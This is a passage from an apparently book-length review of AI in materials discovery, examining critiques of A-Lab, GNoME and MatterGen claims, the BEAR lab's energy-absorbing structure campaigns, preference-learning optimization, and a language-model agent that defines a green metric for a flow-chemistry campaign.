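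Leeman and colleagues call the 50% threshold anomalous by the usual standards of solid-state chemistry. It is sensible for a first search, because a recipe that produces 55% target shows that the route works and gives a chemist something to improve. But it is too low for announcing a new compound, because impurities make the composition hard to measure and their peaks can hide the small peaks that would show order. A-Lab could have used 50% to decide when to move on to the next target, and required a much higher percentage and a measurement of composition before claiming to have discovered a compound.

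The team no longer claims that the set as a whole was new to science. Its corrected supplementary information lists earlier reports of the same or related materials for 44 of the 57 targets. A-Lab failed to make only six of those 44, if the inconclusive compounds and the two finished by hand are not counted as failures. It failed to make nine of the 13 targets for which the team found no earlier report.

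This difference is too large to be likely by chance. The simple explanation is that a compound can probably be made if chemists have already made it or one very like it. The difference makes A-Lab's 63% success rate a poor guide to how well it would do with materials that nobody has reported. In 2023 the team wrote that its success rate showed that calculations can identify "new, stable and synthesizable materials". The corrected sentence omits "new" and "stable".

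That leaves four compounds that might be both made and new: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. The critics dispute all four. They found the original fits for the last three too poor to count as evidence. For CaNi(PO₃)₄, the predicted pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so the X-ray data do not show whether any calcium entered the crystal.

Whether a compound counts as new can also depend on the date used. Britvin and colleagues described CaFe₂P₂O₉ in 2023 as the mineral crocobelonite. Their paper appeared after the A-Lab team submitted its manuscript in May but before *Nature* published it in November. The critics judged novelty at the date of publication, so they did not count the compound as new, although it was the only one whose synthesis they found convincing.

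## GNoME and MatterGen: predicted crystals counted as discoveries

A-Lab took its targets from a database of calculated crystals. GNoME, from Google DeepMind, and MatterGen, from Microsoft, are programs that predict new ones. They matter here because laboratories can use their predictions as targets, and because their developers presented counts of predictions as evidence of discovery. In November 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals, almost all of which existed only as calculations.

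### Energy above the convex hull

Both programs judge a crystal mainly by its calculated stability, which A-Lab's team also used to choose targets. For two elements, A and B, chemists can plot the energy per atom of every known compound against its share of B, with the pure elements set at zero energy. The convex hull is the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. Compounds on the line are stable at absolute zero, while a compound above it could lower its energy by splitting into its neighbours on the line. The compound's height above the line is called its energy above the hull.

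Suppose a database contains only A, B and the compound AB, which has an energy of −600 meV per atom. A program then proposes three more compounds.

| Candidate | Energy (meV per atom) | Old hull at that composition | Distance from old hull | Distance from updated hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −350 | −300 | 50 below | 0 |
| A₂B | −420 | −400 | 20 below | 13 above |
| AB₃ | −250 | −300 | 50 above | 50 above |

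A₃B and A₂B both count as stable against the old database. But once A₃B joins the hull, the line from A₃B to AB passes through −433 at A₂B's composition, so A₂B is no longer stable. The number of new stable compounds is therefore two against the old database and one against the updated hull.

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used GNoME to predict 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier databases. After the team added its own predictions to the comparison, only 381,000 of them (17%) were on the convex hull. That figure is also provisional, because later predictions can push these crystals off the hull, as GNoME's predictions did to at least 5,000 older entries.

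### How GNoME reached its count

The main method was a loop that ran entirely on computers:

1. Replace some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with another element. Over the whole project, this gave more than a billion candidates.
2. Predict each candidate's energy with a neural network and keep the promising ones.
3. Calculate the energies of those candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method.
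4. Add the results to the training data and repeat.

After six rounds, DFT calculations confirmed more than 80% of the structures the network picked as stable, up from less than 6% at the start. The researchers also adjusted the substitution rules to favour unfamiliar combinations of elements, and for most of the work they allowed only compositions missing from two large databases. The loop therefore rewarded low calculated energy and compositions not listed in those databases.

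The count is weak evidence that the crystals can be synthesized. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other researchers had made independently. These matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but 736 out of 381,000 is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. The team also recalculated some energies with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. This checks the calculation but doesn't test whether a chemist could make the crystals. The paper lists synthesizability as an open problem.

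The count is even weaker evidence that the crystals are useful. The researchers searched their list for possible applications and found 528 promising lithium-ion conductors for batteries, but they selected these using calculated properties.

### Cheetham and Seshadri's three criteria

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined some of the entries. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they proposed that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. They considered a material credible if chemists could produce its structure and composition in an experiment, novel if it was more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and useful if there was at least some evidence of utility. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three criteria.

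They looked through the first 250 of 2,047 entries that GNoME's developers had placed in a public online collection. The table gives four of their examples.

| Predicted compound | Objection |
|---|---|
| TbSmF₃₀ | Terbium and samarium normally bind about six fluorine atoms between them, not thirty, and the structure contains loose fluorine molecules |
| TbSmSeO₂ | The two metals are so alike that they would mix at random, giving a known type of structure |
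| K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ | It is almost identical to a known phosphate, K₃Nd(PO₄)₂ |
| AcPO₃ | Actinium is intensely radioactive, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it |

Some of these problems affect many entries. In the full list of 384,870 stable structures, Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 with actinium, promethium or protactinium, and another 23,529 with technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list, and a filter could remove them in seconds.

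Disorder is harder to filter out. The critics found that the two most common symmetry types among the ICSD's experimental structures account for about 16% of those structures but only about 2% of GNoME's. About a third of GNoME's structures have one of four low-symmetry types that are rare among known crystals. The critics' main explanation is the problem that had affected A-Lab's targets: the calculations order elements that would usually mix, which lowers the symmetry. Leeman and colleagues noticed the same pattern in a small part of GNoME. GNoME's substitution method probably contributed, since 61% of the 381,000 crystals trace back to a step that replaced only some of an element's atoms.

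Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the full list and found that every one had a known structure type. This is good evidence that most entries are variations on known structures, but even if a quarter of the list had new structure types, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. Merchant and colleagues had used software to count more than 45,500 new structure types. Cheetham and Seshadri expected some of these to be real, but not many.

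The developers had already conceded part of this, since their paper also lists disorder as an open problem, but they did not reduce their count. In slides from October 2024, six months after the critique, GNoME developer Aykol (2024) still described more than 400,000 "new stable inorganic materials" and cited the 736 matches.

### Steering MatterGen towards a property

GNoME's loop had no target property, but MatterGen lets users specify one. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on 607,683 calculated crystals (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). During training, software gradually scrambled each crystal's elements, atomic positions and repeating unit, and a neural network learned to reverse the scrambling. To generate a crystal, MatterGen starts from a random arrangement and corrects it step by step.

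To steer the corrections, the researchers added small modules to the network that take a property value as an input. They then trained it further on crystals with known values. For bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, they needed only 5,000 examples. At each step, the network works out one correction with the target and one without it. The software combines them as

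correction = c₀ + g(c₁ − c₀)

where c₀ ignores the target, c₁ takes it into account and g sets the strength of the steering. When g is greater than 1, the software exaggerates the difference that the target makes.

Users can also set two targets at once. In a search for magnets, the researchers asked for high magnetic density and a low supply-risk score. Cobalt and gadolinium, which often cause supply problems, almost disappeared from the results. The second target directly includes supply risk, which a search for magnetism alone would omit, although Zeni and colleagues note that a practical magnet must meet several other requirements.

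The main measure of MatterGen's general performance was the share of its structures that were stable, unique and new. The three terms have narrow definitions:

- Stable means no more than 100 meV per atom above the hull.
- Unique means different from everything else MatterGen generated in the same run.
- New means that software found no match in a reference set of about 968,000 structures.

Microsoft gives a combined rate of 38.57%. The share of structures counted as stable depends heavily on the threshold. About 75% of generated structures were within 100 meV of the hull, but only 3% were below the hull. In the example above, AB₃ would count as stable under MatterGen's threshold but not under GNoME's.

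A referee objected to this threshold, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The researchers replied that a limit of zero would have excluded the one compound they had made, TaCr₂O₆, whose predicted structure is 24 meV per atom above the hull. Chemists make many compounds slightly above the hull, so some allowance is reasonable. But the researchers' sample was disordered, and the 24 meV figure applies to the ordered crystal.

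### TaCr₂O₆: the target and the measurement

The researchers generated 8,192 candidates for each of four bulk moduli: 50, 100, 150 and 200 gigapascals (GPa). They filtered them for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen, which left 75. Experts picked four to make, and one synthesis succeeded. It produced a tantalum chromium oxide in which the two metals were mixed at random.

| | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
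|---|---|
| Target | 200 |
| DFT prediction for the ordered crystal | 222 |
| Average of four measurements | 158 ± 11 |
| Highest measurement, used as the best estimate | 169 |

Zeni and colleagues report a result within 20% of the target, based on their highest measurement, which was 15.5% too low. The average was 21% too low. They used the highest because the sample probably contained gaps, which would make the material seem softer than it is.

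The measurement was also indirect. The researchers pressed a tiny tip into the sample to obtain its stiffness under a one-way load, called Young's modulus (E), and converted it with

K = E / [3(1 − 2ν)]

Here K is the bulk modulus and ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material bulges sideways when squeezed. They used a calculated ratio of 0.30. With a ratio of 0.25, the best estimate of K would fall from 169 to 135 GPa, and with 0.33 it would rise to 199 GPa.

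One compound is weak evidence that steering works in the laboratory, but the evidence from calculations is stronger. MatterGen's candidates included 95 known compounds that were absent from its training data and whose bulk moduli the team could calculate. These moduli differed from their targets by an average of 23 GPa.

### Was the compound already known?

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the compound was not new. The critique first circulated as a preprint and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2026. Chemists reported a closely related oxide, TaCrO₄, in 1971 and determined its structure the following year. It has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, mixed at random in the same arrangement as in MatterGen's compound. The repeating units of the two compounds differ in length by at most 0.6%.

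TaCrO₄ was also in MatterGen's data. The disordered version was in the reference set that the researchers used to check novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions.

Juelsholt then refitted the published X-ray data. Zeni and colleagues had found twice as much chromium as tantalum in the compound, and 2% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity. Juelsholt found 1.3 times as much chromium as tantalum, and 10% chromium oxide. He attributes the difference to a setting in the original fit that implied the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. His fit matches the data better, but it required a correction that depends on unknown details of the instrument. He accepts that his composition may also be wrong.

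The known compound may even meet the target better. Juelsholt cites a bulk modulus of 181 GPa for TaCrO₄, which is 19 GPa from the target of 200, while the best estimate for the new sample is 31 GPa away. This removes one reason for calling the new composition an advance, though it doesn't prove that TaCrO₄ is stiffer, because the difference between the two compounds is about the size of the measurement error.

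Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing. Their comments on these points come from the earlier peer review. One referee, citing Leeman and colleagues, had warned that absence from a database was not enough to establish novelty. In response, Zeni and colleagues wrote software that checks whether a predicted crystal is an ordered version of a known disordered one, and added about 117,700 disordered structures to the reference set. TaCr₂O₆ still passed as new. In the published paper, they warn that structures they count as different could be alloys of the same elements in different proportions.

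Another referee doubted that the charges in TaCr₂O₆ could balance. The team replied with X-ray measurements that showed tantalum with a charge of 5+ and chromium with charges of both 3+ and 4+. Half the chromium would have to be 4+ in TaCr₂O₆, compared with about a quarter in Juelsholt's composition. Because both compositions contain both kinds of chromium, detecting both does not show which composition is correct, but accurately measuring their proportions in the crystal could.

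Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, so MatterGen did not simply copy an entry from its training data. But chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium form oxides of this kind over a wide range of proportions. Another composition in that range would need a special property to count as a discovery, and 169 GPa is not special. The referee who questioned the charges also pointed out that chemists had made one of the three failed targets, Cr₂MoO₆, under high pressure in 1978.

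### What the metrics rewarded and what the critics wanted

| Measure | What earns a good score | What the critics asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Energy relative to the hull | A low calculated energy for an ordered crystal at absolute zero | A crystal that forms at the temperatures chemists use |
| No match in a database | A formula or structure that software treats as different | A meaningful difference from known compounds |
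| Closeness to a property target | A calculated value near the target | Evidence that the compound is useful |

Each measure is a proxy that a large search can exploit. The critics note that the 14 rare earths and yttrium have very similar chemistry. If a known crystal has three sets of positions for rare-earth atoms, putting a different one of these 15 elements in each set gives 15 × 14 × 13, or 2,730, ordered crystals. All 2,730 could count as new and stable if their calculated energies are low enough, but a chemist who tried to make them would probably get disordered versions of one known structure.

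### The case for long lists

A list can be valuable even if most of its entries are useless. If one in 1,000 of GNoME's 381,000 crystals proved useful, the list would contain 381 useful materials. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that most breakthroughs in materials, including high-temperature superconductors and lithium-ion batteries, came from exploring known compounds. A list ten times as long should therefore improve the odds of another breakthrough. They also found GNoME's overall compositions credible, even where the arrangement of atoms was not.

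At A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, trying every predicted crystal once would take about 300 years. Laboratories therefore need quick filters to shorten the list, such as a search for known disordered relatives and a limit on radioactive elements. Wrongly including an uninteresting compound does little harm when the list is used to choose what to make and a later filter removes it, but it matters much more when the number of compounds on the list is presented as the result.

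The calculated energies can also help chemists make crystals other than the predicted ones, by indicating which by-products might compete with a target. Aykol cites work by Miura and colleagues, who used GNoME's stability predictions to guide experiments and made new chlorides containing four elements. This is stronger evidence of practical value than the 736 matches, because other researchers made those crystals without GNoME's help.

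Chemists have made few of the predicted crystals. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, contrasts millions of predicted structures with the several hundred that chemists had made by the time of publication. MatterGen has also generated more than 2,000 known crystals that were missing from its training data, so chemists could probably make some of its other proposals. The last two figures count crystals that exist, whether or not anyone uses them in a battery, a magnet or any other device.

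## Impact-absorbing structures: people changing the objective mid-campaign

Most of the campaigns described so far kept one objective throughout. A mechanical-testing laboratory at Boston University did the same in 2020. In a later campaign lasting about two years, its researchers changed the objective, the search space and the equipment as results came in. Both campaigns looked for 3D-printed plastic structures that absorb energy when crushed, like the padding in a helmet or the crumple zone of a car.

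### The 2020 study: one objective throughout

The laboratory is called BEAR, for Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher. Five 3D printers stand around a robot arm, which takes each finished part to a scale and then to a machine that crushes it and records the force.

Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, used BEAR to maximize toughness, the energy a part absorbs as it is crushed. They calculated it as the area under the force-displacement curve. The machine stopped at 4.8 kilonewtons, about the weight of half a tonne, because a part that exerts too much force can damage whatever it is meant to protect. A part that reached this limit before it began to give way absorbed little energy and scored badly. The researchers also ended the calculation once the force fell below 50 newtons, so that the fragments of a shattered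 part could not add to its score.

Each part had two discs joined by a ring of hollow columns, and the software could vary the number of columns and their twist, radius and wall thickness. For comparison, the researchers first tested a grid of 600 designs three times each. They then ran six guided campaigns of 100 experiments and printed ten copies of each campaign's predicted best design. Repeats were necessary because the toughness of 240 copies of one design had a standard deviation of 12.8% of the average. Five of the six designs beat the best one predicted from the 1,800 grid tests.

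In another campaign, several printers worked in parallel, and the software matched the grid search's result after 32 experiments, 56 times fewer than the grid search needed. The figure is easy to interpret because both searches had the same objective and range of designs, and nobody intervened.

### Energy-absorbing efficiency

Total energy is an awkward measure for comparing structures, because a part can nearly always absorb more if the machine presses harder. Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, therefore used an efficiency,

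K = (1/σₜ) ∫ σ dε, from ε = 0 to ε = εₜ

Here σ is the stress, the force divided by the area the part occupies, and ε is the strain, the fraction of the part's height by which the machine has compressed it. The threshold σₜ is the highest stress that the protected object can take, and εₜ is the strain at which the stress first exceeds it. An ideal part would stay at exactly the threshold stress until it was completely flat, giving an efficiency of 100%. A part that stays at half the threshold until it is 80% compressed, and then stiffens sharply, has an efficiency of 40%. Efficiency is measured relative to the ideal part, so it is not the share of a blow's energy that the part absorbs.

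The new structures were tubes with lobed, twisting walls. Each shape was described by 11 parameters, and the printers used seven plastics. Even twelve settings per parameter would give about 5 trillion combinations of shape and plastic. Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab* dates the start of continuous operation to 2021. BEAR typically ran about 50 experiments a day and completed 25,387, of which 13,250 gave valid data. If a part was too malformed to test, the software marked its design as unprintable to avoid choosing similar ones. People later checked these labels.

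The best single result was 75.2%, from a design called Palm in polylactic acid (PLA), a common printing plastic. The previous record was 71.8%, for balsa wood, and the best plastic foam had reached 68.1%. A design's highest reading usually overstates its typical performance, and repeated tests of Palm averaged 73.1%. Fifteen copies of another PLA design, Willow, averaged 73.3%. Both averages are still above the balsa figure.

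### What the researchers changed, and when

Snapp and colleagues highlight three interventions. The last column gives the best efficiency found before each one and the level the search reached afterward.

| Experiment | What the researchers noticed | What they changed | Best efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | One score hid different reasons for failure | The objective | 45% to 55% |
| 15,678 | Many plastic parts had the right mass but the wrong height | How the robot removed parts | 60% to 68% |
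| 17,730 | The model predicted too little for the best designs | The data used to fit the model | 70.6% to 75.2% |

**The objective.** At first, the software selected experiments by their efficiency at one fixed threshold. The three invented structures below show the problem with this, using a threshold of 2 megapascals (MPa). Each stiffens sharply once it is 70% compressed.

| Structure | Stress before it stiffens | Efficiency at 2 MPa | Highest efficiency at any threshold |
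|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Steady at 2.2 MPa | about 0% | 70%, at 2.2 MPa |
| Soft | Steady at 0.2 MPa | 7% | 70%, at 0.2 MPa |
| Collapsing | Brief peak at 2 MPa, then 0.2 MPa | 7% | 7%, at 2 MPa |

The soft structure and the collapsing one score the same, although the soft one has an excellent shape at the wrong strength and the collapsing one has a poor shape. The strong structure scores worst, but slightly thinner walls might make it the best. After the change, the software tracked each structure's highest efficiency and the threshold at which it occurred. Together, these two values distinguish the three cases.

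The new measure, a structure's highest efficiency, is never lower than the old one, its efficiency at a fixed threshold. This difference does not explain the rise from 45% to 55%, because Snapp and colleagues report the highest efficiency for the earlier experiments too. But the earlier search did not optimize this measure, so some improvement was to be expected when the later search did.

The change also meant that the laboratory was now looking for the best structure at whatever stress suited it, rather than at a particular stress. A helmet designer, however, still has a particular stress limit to meet. The researchers partly addressed this problem by finding that the stress threshold at which each plastic performed best correlated strongly with the plastic's compressive strength. A designer can therefore choose a plastic to suit the threshold and then optimize the shape.

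The printers heated their beds after printing to loosen the parts. The researchers worked out that plastic parts were still soft when the robot pulled them off, so they bent and failed the height check. Cooling the parts before removal let the laboratory measure designs it had been discarding, which no change to the objective could have done.

A Gaussian process surrogate model fitted to a wide region of poor designs tends to smooth out a narrow peak. Snapp and Brown show that a model fitted to all 13,250 valid results predicted about 70% for the best designs, whatever their actual performance. Refitting it to 4,060 results near the best one improved those predictions, but 410 results were too few and made them worse.

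The researchers made other changes during the campaign:

- They added a wavy twist to the range of shapes.
- They introduced new plastics and changed which ones the printers held.
- They switched between acquisition functions, including expected improvement and a rule that tests wherever the model is least certain.
- They concentrated on airy designs, after noticing that every structure with an efficiency of at least 65% was between 5% and 21% solid. The software could calculate this before printing.

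Because there were so many changes and no parallel campaign without them, the before-and-after figures don't show how much each change contributed. Snapp and colleagues attribute the large jumps to either human intervention or luck, and say they did not set out to measure how much a self-driving laboratory speeds up research. They argue that fixing the rules for intervention in advance would have made the speedup easier to measure but kept people from responding to unexpected problems.

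### What efficiency left out

The revised objective still did not account for whether a structure could be reused. Willow stayed at about 23% of its original height after the test. Iroko, the best design made from a rubbery polyurethane, recovered about 99% of its height within a minute, but its efficiency averaged only 53%. A structure like Willow could work in a bicycle helmet that people replace after a crash, but a sports helmet that takes repeated blows needs something closer to Iroko.

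The test was also a proxy for an impact. The machine moved at 2 millimetres a minute, so crushing a 20-millimetre part took up to ten minutes, whereas a real impact lasts a fraction of a second. The group had previously shown that slow tests can help predict impact performance, but the campaign did not select for it directly.

A different objective would have favoured other structures. In the 2024 study, nobody was trying to maximize the energy absorbed per gram, and the highest value was 22.8 joules. Stanton reports in *Reimagining the Future of Materials Discovery* that a collaboration with Peter Frazier's group at Cornell University later raised the best value from 26 to 55 joules per gram. The Cornell group was testing new algorithms on BEAR, so the choice of measure does not explain the whole gain.

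### Learning what people want from their choices

In Boston, people had to notice that the objective was inadequate, devise a better one and program it. Some researchers give part of this work to a language-model agent. Others have the software learn from people's choices, so nobody has to set weights in advance or choose from a whole Pareto front.

The usual method is to show somebody two results and ask which is better. Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026), in *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, note that people rank candidates more reliably than they give them calibrated scores. To turn the answers into numbers, the software assigns each design a utility, u, which represents how much people want it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that somebody prefers design a to design b is

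P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(uₐ − u_b)))

If the utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when a's utility is 1 higher and to 95% when it is 3 higher.

Suppose ten engineers are choosing padding for a helmet that has to survive several blows. Design A is 73% efficient but stays crushed, C is 53% efficient but springs back, and B is in between on both. The engineers vote between A and B, and between B and C. The odds in the table are the votes for divided by the votes against, and the model sets the difference in utility equal to the natural logarithm of the odds.

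| Comparison | Votes | Odds | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 7 of 10 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| C over B | 8 of 10 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
| C over A | nobody asked | 9.33 | 2.23 |

Only differences in utility matter, so the software can set A's utility to 0, which puts B at 0.85 and C at 2.23. It can then predict that about 90% of engineers would choose C over A, although none of them has compared the two. It can also fit a surrogate model to the utilities and search for a design that people would prefer to C, without anyone having to say how many points of efficiency a springy part is worth.

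Haltia and colleagues use a similar formula based on the bell curve:

P(a over b) = Φ((uₐ − u_b) / (√2 s))

Here *s* is the typical size of the random error in a judgement. If *a*'s utility is 1 higher than the alternative's, an expert with *s* = 0.5 chooses *a* 92% of the time, and one with *s* = 2 only 64%. The software therefore learns less from each of the second expert's answers.

### A search over problem formulations

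Khatamsaz, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Experimentation*, apply comparisons to the formulation of the problem itself, meaning the choice of what to optimize and how much each property counts. Their motivation was a real campaign, by some of the same researchers, to develop tungsten alloys for use above 2,000 °C. It changed with every batch:

| Batch | Formulation |
|---|---|
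| 1 | Minimum tungsten content, a single crystal structure, a strength above 50 MPa at 2,000 °C, and a narrow range of temperatures over which the alloy solidifies |
| 2 | Higher melting requirement; new limits to keep the alloy ductile |
| 3 | Finer steps in composition; another ductility limit; strength requirement lowered to 40 MPa |
| 4 | One combined objective for strength, ductility and solidification instead of simple filters |
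| 5 | Rhenium allowed as an ingredient; new measures of how well the alloy prints; Bayesian optimization |

The campaign identified several promising alloys, but by a route that a fixed objective would not have allowed. The proposed method automates some of this revision:

1. Choose a formulation, which is a set of weights for the properties of interest.
2. Find the best alloy for those weights.
3. Ask a designer to compare that alloy with the solutions to earlier formulations.
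4. Use the answers to estimate the value of each formulation, and fit a surrogate model to those values.
5. Choose the next formulation by expected improvement.

Testing every formulation would be slow, because four properties with weights in steps of 10% give 286 combinations, each needing its own search for an alloy. Similar weights tend to give similar alloys, so the software can use the surrogate model to skip most of the combinations.

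Khatamsaz and colleagues demonstrated the method on a computer, with alloys of molybdenum, niobium, titanium, vanadium and tungsten for turbine blades. The four properties were yield strength, density, solidification range and a calculated indicator of ductility. The search converged on alloys that met the important performance thresholds. However, a fixed utility function, rather than a designer, supplied the answer to every comparison, so the answers were always consistent and the preferences never changed. The demonstration shows that the software can recover preferences already written as a formula, which is easier than learning from an undecided person.

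The method, like a Pareto front, covers only the properties people have listed. In the tungsten project, people would still have had to think of adding printability or allowing rhenium.

### Voting on measurements, and deciding when to ask

Comparisons are especially useful when a measurement is a whole curve or image that no formula summarizes well. Biswas, Funakubo and Liu (2026), in *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation with Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation*, worked with a microscope that records a spectrum at each point on a material's surface. Their system replaces the usual objective with votes:

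1. The microscope measures a new point.
2. A person compares its spectrum with the best one so far and with a few others picked at random.
3. The Bradley–Terry model turns all the votes into utilities, which serve as the objective for Bayesian optimization.
4. Once the model has enough votes, it starts voting in the person's place. It finds the earlier spectrum most similar to the new one and votes as that spectrum's utility suggests.
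5. At regular intervals, the person reviews these substitute votes and corrects any that are wrong.

Comparing every pair of 100 measurements would take 4,950 votes. Making only five comparisons per new measurement reduces the total to about 500, and the model can provide most of them.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on simulated data and on measurements from a film of lead titanate. They report that it gave experts better control over the search than a conventional objective did. The substitute votes were highly accurate for kinds of spectra the model had already learned, but people were needed to steer it towards new ones. Even an unfamiliar spectrum has a nearest match, so the model may treat a discovery as an uninteresting variation on a known one. If the expert checks every ten rounds, the mistake could misdirect the search until the next check.

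Haltia and colleagues let the software decide when to consult an expert. As in the cost-weighted search for reaction conditions, it divides each option's expected improvement by its cost and picks the option with the highest ratio. Suppose an experiment costs $100 and should improve the result by 2 points, while a question costs $2 of an expert's time and should improve it by 0.1. The experiment gives 0.02 points per dollar and the question 0.05, so the software asks the expert. If the question cost $10, it would give only 0.01, and the software would run the experiment.

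On standard test functions, this method did much better than Bayesian optimization without an expert when questions to the expert were cheap, and about as well when they were expensive or the answers were unreliable. It also clearly outperformed CoExBO, an earlier method that uses comparisons but ignores their cost.

Haltia and colleagues assume that people have already specified how to value each result. Their expert only helps predict which design will score higher, unlike the expert in the microscope study. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) likewise uses "preferences" from a language model as hints about where to search. In an experiment on battery electrolytes, its method took 6 rounds to come within 10% of the best observed value, while the alternatives took more than 10 rounds.

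### Drifting preferences and disagreeing experts

People's preferences change as they see results, so old votes can make the preference model inaccurate. If 8 of 10 engineers choose A over B in January, and 8 of 10 choose B over A in June, the pooled votes are 10 to 10. The engineers then appear indifferent in the model, which was not true in either month. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* warns that the existing method ColaBO accepts preferences only at the start and could become unstable if they were revised repeatedly.

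An alloy's strength is the same whether or not the designers still care about it, so a laboratory can keep its measurements and replace only the judgements. Khatamsaz and colleagues cite this as an advantage over restarting a campaign each time the aim changes. Dating every vote would let the software give recent votes more weight or have people repeat the comparisons that matter most.

Disagreement between experts is harder to resolve. Suppose the ten helmet engineers compare C with A, and only 6 choose C, instead of the 9 the model predicted. No set of utilities can match all three results. The closest fit gives B a 57% chance of beating A (the actual vote was 70%), C a 67% chance of beating B (80%), and C a 73% chance of beating A (60%). The engineers may have been careless, but they may also belong to two groups, one that cares about a single severe blow and one that cares about repeated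 use, and a single utility for each design cannot represent that difference.

Khatamsaz and colleagues suggest that a computer program could arbitrate impartially between experts from different fields. It could apply the same rule to everyone, but somebody would still have to decide how much each expert's opinion counts. Fitting a separate utility function for each group would at least show whether the groups want different products.

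### Is a mid-campaign change moving the target?

Changing the objective after seeing results also gives readers reason to suspect that the researchers picked a measure on which their material happens to look good. If a material has a 5% chance of looking exceptional on any one measure by luck, and the researchers can choose among ten unrelated measures afterwards, it has about a 40% chance of looking exceptional on at least one.

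The Boston campaign is a weak example of this problem. When the researchers changed the objective, their best efficiency on the new measure was 45%, far below balsa wood's. Palm's record came at experiment 21,285, more than 16,000 experiments later, and the average of its repeated tests also beat balsa. A change that immediately made an existing sample the record-holder would deserve much more suspicion.

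Researchers can make such changes easier to judge by recording the date, the reason and the results known at the time. Snapp and colleagues published a summary of their significant interventions along with the data. If researchers also keep the full stress curves, not just the scores, anyone can recalculate earlier results with a new objective. But recalculation cannot correct a fault in the method, such as the robot bending a part.

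Excluding data needs similar care. Snapp and Brown consider it easier to justify excluding experiments based on their position in the search space than on their results, because a real discovery is likely to look like an outlier. A laboratory can also keep the objective unchanged during the last part of a campaign and test the winning design on new samples.

None of these precautions shows whether a change caused the improvement that followed it. Researchers could use the published data to simulate the campaign with and without each change, but such simulations can be misleading. In the 2020 study, even a model fitted to 1,800 real tests failed to identify the toughest design.

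## Óptima: a language-model agent that writes the objective

In Boston, people revised the objective themselves. *La Agente Óptima*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers in Toronto, Amsterdam and elsewhere, describes a language-model agent called Óptima that does much of this work. A person states an aim in ordinary words, and the agent turns it into variables, limits and an objective, then monitors the campaign as results come in.

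Óptima uses a separate optimization service to fit the surrogate model and pick most of the recipes. A second agent writes a program that runs the campaign, and this program calls the main agent only when something fails or a decision is needed. In the flow-chemistry campaign, the main agent picked the first 6 recipes and the service picked the other 17.

The agent also works within limits it cannot change. On the flow-chemistry platform, a control program rejects any request the hardware cannot carry out, and a technician at the bench must certify the vials before any reaction starts.

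### A green score written on request

The flow-chemistry campaign used light and a photocatalyst to attach a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to a molecule. Trifluoroacetic anhydride (TFAA) supplied the group, and a pyridine N-oxide activated the TFAA. The software could choose among five photocatalysts and two activators. It could also vary the amounts of catalyst, TFAA and activator, the light intensity and the time in the reactor. A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument measured the yield from the product's fluorine signal.

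The operator asked the agent to maximize yield first and, as a secondary objective, "a green metric of your choice". A person therefore decided that greenness mattered, and the agent decided what it meant. It wrote

green score = 100 − 25 × (c + t + a + p)

Here c, t and a are the amounts of catalyst, TFAA and activator, each scaled from 0 at the minimum of its allowed range to 1 at the maximum. The light term, p, is the light intensity as a fraction of full power, multiplied by the reaction time, which is scaled in the same way. All four terms have the same weight. The table shows how the first recipe's score is calculated, with amounts in molecules per molecule of starting material.

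| Term | Allowed range | First recipe | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.0025 | 12.5 |
| TFAA | 0.9 to 3.5 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Activator | 0.9 to 3.0 | 1.8 | 10.7 |
| Light × time | 0 to 100%, 2 to 90 minutes | 50%, 30 minutes | 4.0 |
| Green score | | | 60.3 |

Equal weights still determine how the amounts of different reagents trade off against each other. An extra 0.001 equivalents of catalyst lowers the score by 8.3 points, as much as an extra 0.87 equivalents of TFAA. For each mole of starting material, this is about 1 gram of catalyst against 180 grams of TFAA. That ratio may be reasonable, since some of the catalysts contain iridium or ruthenium, but it comes from the widths of the ranges in the operator's files, and nobody worked it out from prices or environmental data. If the files had allowed up to 0.007 equivalents of catalyst, the same extra gram would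 have lowered the score by half as much.

The score omits the solvent, the rinsing between experiments and product purification. It also does not account for which catalyst the recipe uses, so it would not reflect a gain from replacing iridium with the metal-free catalyst on the list. TFAA counts only by amount, although it is corrosive and reacts with water to form trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in the environment.

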